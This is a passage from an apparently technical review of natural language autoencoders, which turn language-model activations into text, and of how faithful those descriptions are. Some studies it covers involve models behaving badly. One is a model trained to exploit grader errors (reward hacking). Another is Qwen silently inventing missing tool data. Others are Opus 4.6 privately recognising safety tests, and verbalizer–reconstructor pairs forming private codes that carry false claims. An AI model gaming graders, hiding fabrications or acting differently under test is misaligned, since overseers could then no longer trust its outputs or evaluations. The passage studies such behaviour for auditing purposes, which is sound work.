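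The test used one activation from near the end of each conversation, and methods that read the activation directly also gained no more than about 30%. Some of the missing detail may therefore have been hard for any method to read from that activation. That explanation does not apply to a second test, in which a linear probe could tell from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

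Šekrst and Geld's objection matters most when there is no other way to check a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect when Opus 4.6 recognises a safety test without saying so. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and making the evaluations more realistic tended to reduce these mentions. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would give the same pattern. They also criticise Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, for saying that activations encode "Claude's thoughts". The technical paper treats the descriptions as hypotheses to be tested, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

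### Training the target model to be easier to read

Dingeto's answer, published in July 2026, is to change the target model. Dingeto first studies small models trained on template stories and marketplace scenes, where the researcher knows every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote false claims that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

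The proposed method, RECAP, adds small linear probes to the target model's own training:

L(total) = L(language) + w L(probes)

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second, weighted by w, is low when the probes can read chosen facts from an activation. Training therefore pushes the model to keep those facts in a linearly readable form.

In the template models, newly trained probes then recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and new NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, without private codes. The language loss rose by only 0.001 nats. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the chosen content was whether certain words had appeared. With 64 such words, the AUC of new probes rose from about 0.8 to between 0.97 and 0.99, and the language loss rose by about 0.01 nats. But new verbalizers stated this content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, though they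 almost never did so for the ordinary model. With 512 words, the language loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

RECAP is useful for checking a verbalizer on known topics. When an adversary edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, a probe of the RECAP model still detected the false claims with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary model, which is no better than chance. However, RECAP requires someone to choose the content before training, and the main attraction of NLAs was avoiding that requirement. RECAP also makes facts decodable without showing that the model uses them.

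### Secret words in differently trained models

The evidence so far suggests that a verbalizer can do well by recovering the gist of the text. To test whether it can also describe what a model has learned, researchers need models that are given the same text but have learned different things.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to showing that a description can recover a fact from the activations themselves. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in the systems that grade its answers. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of those errors. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the study, although the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it could have produced the name from its own weights rather than from the activations.

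Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using verbalizers trained for the original models. They returned to the secret-word task with three fine-tuned copies of each of four open-weight models, one copy for each word ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). They then ran the unchanged verbalizers on the copies' activations.

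At positions where all three copies of a model had received identical text, the description included the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge would produce the same description for all three copies, so the difference must come from the activations.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned copy's activation and the original model's, as Karvonen and colleagues had done with an oracle. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most copies. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the models didn't need to write anything.

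It isn't obvious that a verbalizer trained on ordinary activations should be able to describe a difference between two of them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore tested it on word analogies, with vectors such as

h("king") − h("man") + h("woman")

For vectors read at the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. For analogies in which the third word's activation alone never led to the right answer, the success rate was still 77% to 82%.

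These are good reasons to think that NLA descriptions can contain information from the activation that is not in the text. They don't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a description that includes "moon" identifies something in the activation but doesn't show what the model does with it.

### New tests and longer training

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) introduced tests that resemble model auditing. All the tests use Qwen3-8B, with an NLA for layer 24.

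The first group concerns latent knowledge, which the model has but doesn't report well when asked. Qwen had to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. It received either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the clues, and Qwen's activations apparently encoded them even though Qwen couldn't use them in its answer. Part of the descriptions' advantage may come from their number, since Qwen received eight for each of several positions.

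Another test is whether a judge can tell from a description of an activation if a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. The hint counted as the cause if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. The judge read a description of the activation at the last mark. The text Qwen saw shows which option was marked, but not whether the mark changed its answer.

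In a third test, the researchers gave Qwen office tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented the missing information without saying so. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the activations encoded the fact that the information was invented. Results varied too much between training runs to support comparisons between different NLAs.

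Bazzani and Mossing then changed the NLA in three ways:

- The verbalizer receives activations from layers 8 to 35 instead of one layer, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This helped with concepts and secret words that were easier to read in early layers.
- It also receives a weighted average of activations from earlier positions, which helped it identify when a book was written.
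- For the last 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate.

The third change works only when used sparingly. Applying the reward throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. For a notice about a university's Korean programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities. The NLA with the longer factuality training gave a safer but less useful description, calling it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

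More ordinary training didn't reliably help either. All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 steps. By step 500, secret-word recovery had improved further, and the hint and blogger-age scores were about the same. But the scores for a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer had fallen, even though reconstruction was still improving.

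One explanation is that the verbalizer could satisfy the objective by repeating the context word for word, because the reconstructor could then run its layers on that text and obtain nearly the same activation. With long training, copied phrases could therefore displace information that matters to an auditor but contributes little to the vector.

There is some evidence for this. Bazzani and Mossing trained another NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions repeated a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64. With descriptions, this NLA reached about 0.8. An FVE in the usual range is therefore possible without any interpretation. The copying did not seem to hurt this NLA's other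 scores much, so copying can't fully explain the decline.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw descriptions quote the text, but the descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens, too few to copy their longest inputs in full. They found no general decline in performance on their own tests during training. Most of those tests were for information that a reader could get from the text, and copying would preserve that information.

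### Counts and exact positions

Nobody seems to have tested whether NLA descriptions capture how often a word has occurred or a token's exact position. The descriptions do sometimes include numbers. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to work out a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had already computed the right answer, 491, and a separate method for tracing its computation supported this. This result may not extend to running counts, because the model was about to write 491, while a running count may never appear in the output.

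The objective also rewards the verbalizer little for mentioning a count. If a count accounts for 1% of the variance in a layer's activations, describing it perfectly can raise FVE by only about 0.01. When space is limited, describing the topic or the last few words will usually raise FVE more.

Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a good model for a first test, because researchers have already located its count of characters since the last line break and trained NLAs on its activations. They could edit that count without changing the text and check whether the description changes too. The test would need an NLA for an early layer, where the count is clearest, but the published NLAs mostly read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
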